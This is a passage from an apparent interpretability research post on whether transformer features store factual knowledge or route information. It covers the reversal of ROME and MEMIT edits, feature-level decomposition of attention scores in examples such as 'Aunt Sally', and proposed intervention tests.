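| Model | Method | Weights set to zero in the masked layer | Unseen edits reversed |
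|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 10.0% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ROME | 10.0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 15.3% | 68% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% |

An edit counts as reversed if the model again prefers the original answer to the new one. Since the mask has no information about individual facts, the original answers must still have been in the model. They may have been in other layers, though, so the result doesn't show that the edited layer still stored them.

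Holmov and colleagues argue that the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and that later layers attend to it so much that they no longer retrieve the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, the original answer had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, while the new answer had a probability of 0.87 after a ROME edit. Applying the mask during editing reduced the success rate from 98% to 38%.

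If this is right, these edits work largely by changing how the model routes information. That makes Circuit-Diff harder to interpret, because some features that appear after a MEMIT edit may reflect the strong signal rather than how the model normally recalls a fact.

Where a fact appears to be located also depends on the method. Causal tracing pointed to the end of the subject's name. *SCAN* (2026), a circuit-based editing method, instead places about half of the relevant nodes at the last token, in tests on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B with the first 1,000 facts of a standard test set. Many of those nodes could be output features that only express an answer retrieved elsewhere.

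Most editing studies concern facts because facts have a clear target and established tests. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that the results of these studies may therefore not apply to other kinds of learning. The edit from "are" to "is" extends the results to grammar but has the same weakness as the edits to facts.

### Three meanings of routing

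Researchers use "routing" for at least three different effects, and a feature can have one without the others:

| Effect | What the feature changes | Example | Does a graph with fixed attention show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving information | which positions the model attends to | near-end features in couplets | no |
| Gating | whether a later feature passes its threshold | "say a capital" features helping to activate "say Austin" | partly |
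| Choosing a type of output | which category of tokens becomes more likely | features that promote numbers in general | yes |

A transcoder feature adds its output only at its own position, so it can't carry information to another position. Attention heads do that, and the feature can affect where they attend. It can change the query at the position a head attends from, which determines what the head matches, or the key at an earlier position, which determines whether that position matches.

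A small example shows why an ordinary attribution graph misses this. Suppose a head can attend to either of two words, with attention scores of 2 and 0. The softmax gives the first word 88% of the attention. At full attention, the information the head copies from that word would raise the right answer's logit by 10, so at 88% it contributes 8.8. If a line-ending feature produces the entire score of 2, then without that feature both scores are 0, the first word gets 50% of the attention, and the contribution falls to 5.

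The feature therefore accounts for 3.8 of the logit. But the graph keeps the attention at 88% and assigns all 8.8 to the word the head copied from. If the line-ending feature has no other effect, it has no influence in the graph, and pruning removes it.

Gating is easier to see, but its effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a later feature activates only when its input exceeds 5, and it receives 4 from a Texas feature and 2 from a feature for the final "is". The "is" feature supplies only a third of the input, but removing it switches the later feature off. Removing the Texas feature does the same, so ablation can't show which of the two determines the answer. Substitution can, because replacing Texas with California should change the answer, while replacing "is" with another verb should not, as long as the later feature remains active.

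A feature that selects a type of output can also store knowledge. A "say a capital" feature doesn't determine which capital the model names, but it must store which cities are capitals to promote Austin and not Houston.

There is some evidence that models hold content and produce output partly through different features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* builds attribution graphs for the score of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from the model's activations, and compares them with ordinary graphs for the next token. The table shows what happened in Gemma-2-2B after removing features that appear in only one of the two graphs:

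| Concept | Features removed | Probe score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | none | 102.5 | – |
| Toxicity | only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% |
| Toxicity | only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% |
| Truthfulness | none | 41.9 | – |
| Truthfulness | only in the probe's graph | 29.8 | 25% |
| Truthfulness | only in the token's graph | 41.8 | 100% |

The separation is nearly complete for toxicity but weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features also changed a quarter of the next tokens. But the features that affect only the next token aren't necessarily non-semantic, since they could easily include the "Say Austin" feature.

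### How features direct attention

To show the first kind of routing, Kamath and colleagues break attention scores down into pairs of features. A head's score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the query position $q$ and the key position $k$. If each of those vectors is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\; d_i^{T} W_{QK}\, d_j$$

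Here $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the activation and decoder vector of a feature at the query position, $a_j$ and $d_j$ are those of a feature at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's query-key matrix. If the two activations are 3 and 2 and the product of the vectors and the matrix is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the attention score. The full calculation also has terms for the bias and for the part of the residual stream that the features don't reconstruct.

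Kamath and colleagues use SAE features from the residual stream of each layer instead of transcoder features. The possible chains of attention heads between two distant transcoder features are too numerous to examine individually. With features at every layer, each arrow can pass through only one layer of heads, so the researchers can calculate how much each head contributes. But arrows through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may be harder to interpret or may apply only to the prompt being studied.

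One of their examples is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong arrow from "Sally" to the output, which explains where the name came from but not why the model attended to it. The new method gives two steps:

1. At the first "Sally", features for first names match features on "Aunt" for titles that come before names. The heads with this match copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", which now has features showing that it is the name of an aunt.
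2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" for two reasons. They favour names in general, and they favour names of aunts and uncles in particular. These heads copy the name to the end of the prompt, where it activates "say Sally" features.

Some of these features are clearly non-semantic. "The last token was 'Aunt'" describes a position, and "title before a name" describes a type of word. "Name of an aunt or uncle" is a borderline case, because it describes both a family relationship and the word's role in the sentence.

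Kamath and colleagues then tested the second step. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only from the calculation of the attention scores, and only in the heads that mattered most for copying the name. This left the information those heads could copy unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

This is strong evidence of routing. The features helped the model find the right name without supplying it, and when the model could no longer find the name, it still produced the right type of word. The researchers had to change about 3% to 10% of all heads, and they suspect this is because other heads compensate. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

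Other work finds non-semantic features with similar roles. To complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model has to pick the name that occurs only once. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) uses SAEs trained on attention outputs and finds that GPT-2 small tracks whether a name comes before or after "and", rather than the positions of the names, as researchers had thought. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". One of the features behind this attention represents an "-ea" sound at the end of a line.

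But semantic features direct attention too. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of attention heads that attend to "banana" if the color fits and another set that do so if it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues changed only the queries for these heads, making the model treat "yellow" more like "red". The first set then attended less to "banana", the second set attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

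The heads moved information from "banana" that included fairly generic noun features and some banana features. Semantic features therefore determined the routing, while the information moved was partly non-semantic, which is almost the reverse of what one might expect. The knowledge that bananas are yellow affected the answer by changing where the model attended.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found similar evidence with a different method. It split attention scores in language models into interpretable parts. Some represent semantic categories, and others represent binding, meaning which items in a text belong together. We therefore can't infer a feature's role in attention from whether its label is semantic.

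A position's attention score doesn't fully determine how much attention it receives, because that also depends on the scores of the other positions. A position can gain attention because another's score falls. Kamath and colleagues can see such negative contributions but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

### Tests for one feature

Four interventions could help to establish what a particular non-semantic feature does:

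| Test | If the feature stores the answer | If it only routes | Related experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the subject but keep the sentence structure | it becomes inactive or keeps promoting the old answer | it stays active while the answer changes | inhibiting Dallas left "say a capital" largely unchanged |
| Activate it in an unrelated prompt | it promotes the same answer | it changes the type of output or where the model attends | amplifying end-of-line features ended lines early |
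| Edit its decoder so that it no longer promotes the answer directly | the answer becomes less likely | little changes | changing "are" to "is" with ROME |
| Remove its effect on attention scores alone | little changes | the model uses a different earlier word, or none | the "Aunt Sally" intervention |

No single test is enough to tell whether a feature stores knowledge or routes information. Changing the subject of a sentence can show that a feature doesn't store a particular fact, but not that it stores nothing. For example, the feature that completes "in large part" would stay active whatever the sentence was about, even though it stores a phrase.

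A routing feature may have little effect when activated in a new prompt if the prompt contains nothing for it to route. For example, the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature would probably do little in a text with no names. The new prompt should therefore contain several names, so that the feature can change which one the model picks.

The ROME experiment is only a loose match for the third test, since it changes an MLP's weights for one subject rather than one feature's decoder. A closer version would remove only the part of the decoder vector $d$ that raises the answer's logit directly:

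$$d' = d - (d \cdot u)\,u$$

where $u$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction that raises that logit. This leaves the rest of the feature's output for later features and heads to use. It also avoids the problem that Wang and Veitch identified, because it only removes an effect and doesn't search for a change that produces the desired answer. It would miss an answer that the feature promotes through later layers, so a small effect wouldn't rule out storage.

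The last test detects only routing through attention. It would not detect a feature that chooses the type of output, or one that only gates later features at its own position.

The results are most useful in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching off a feature completely lowers the right answer's logit by 3:

| Feature | Switched off completely | Direct promotion removed | Effect on attention removed | Likely role |
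|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | −2.6 | −0.1 | stores the answer |
| B | −3.0 | −0.2 | −2.5 | directs attention |
| C | −3.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | works through later features |

The parts don't have to add up to 3, because thresholds and the softmax make the effects interact. Feature C would need another test, in which the researcher freezes the later features one group at a time.

The near-end features in couplets seem to direct attention to the end of the first line, so they would be good candidates for this comparison. Removing them only from the queries of the five attention heads that Hanna and Ameisen redirected would show how much of the features' effect depends on those queries.
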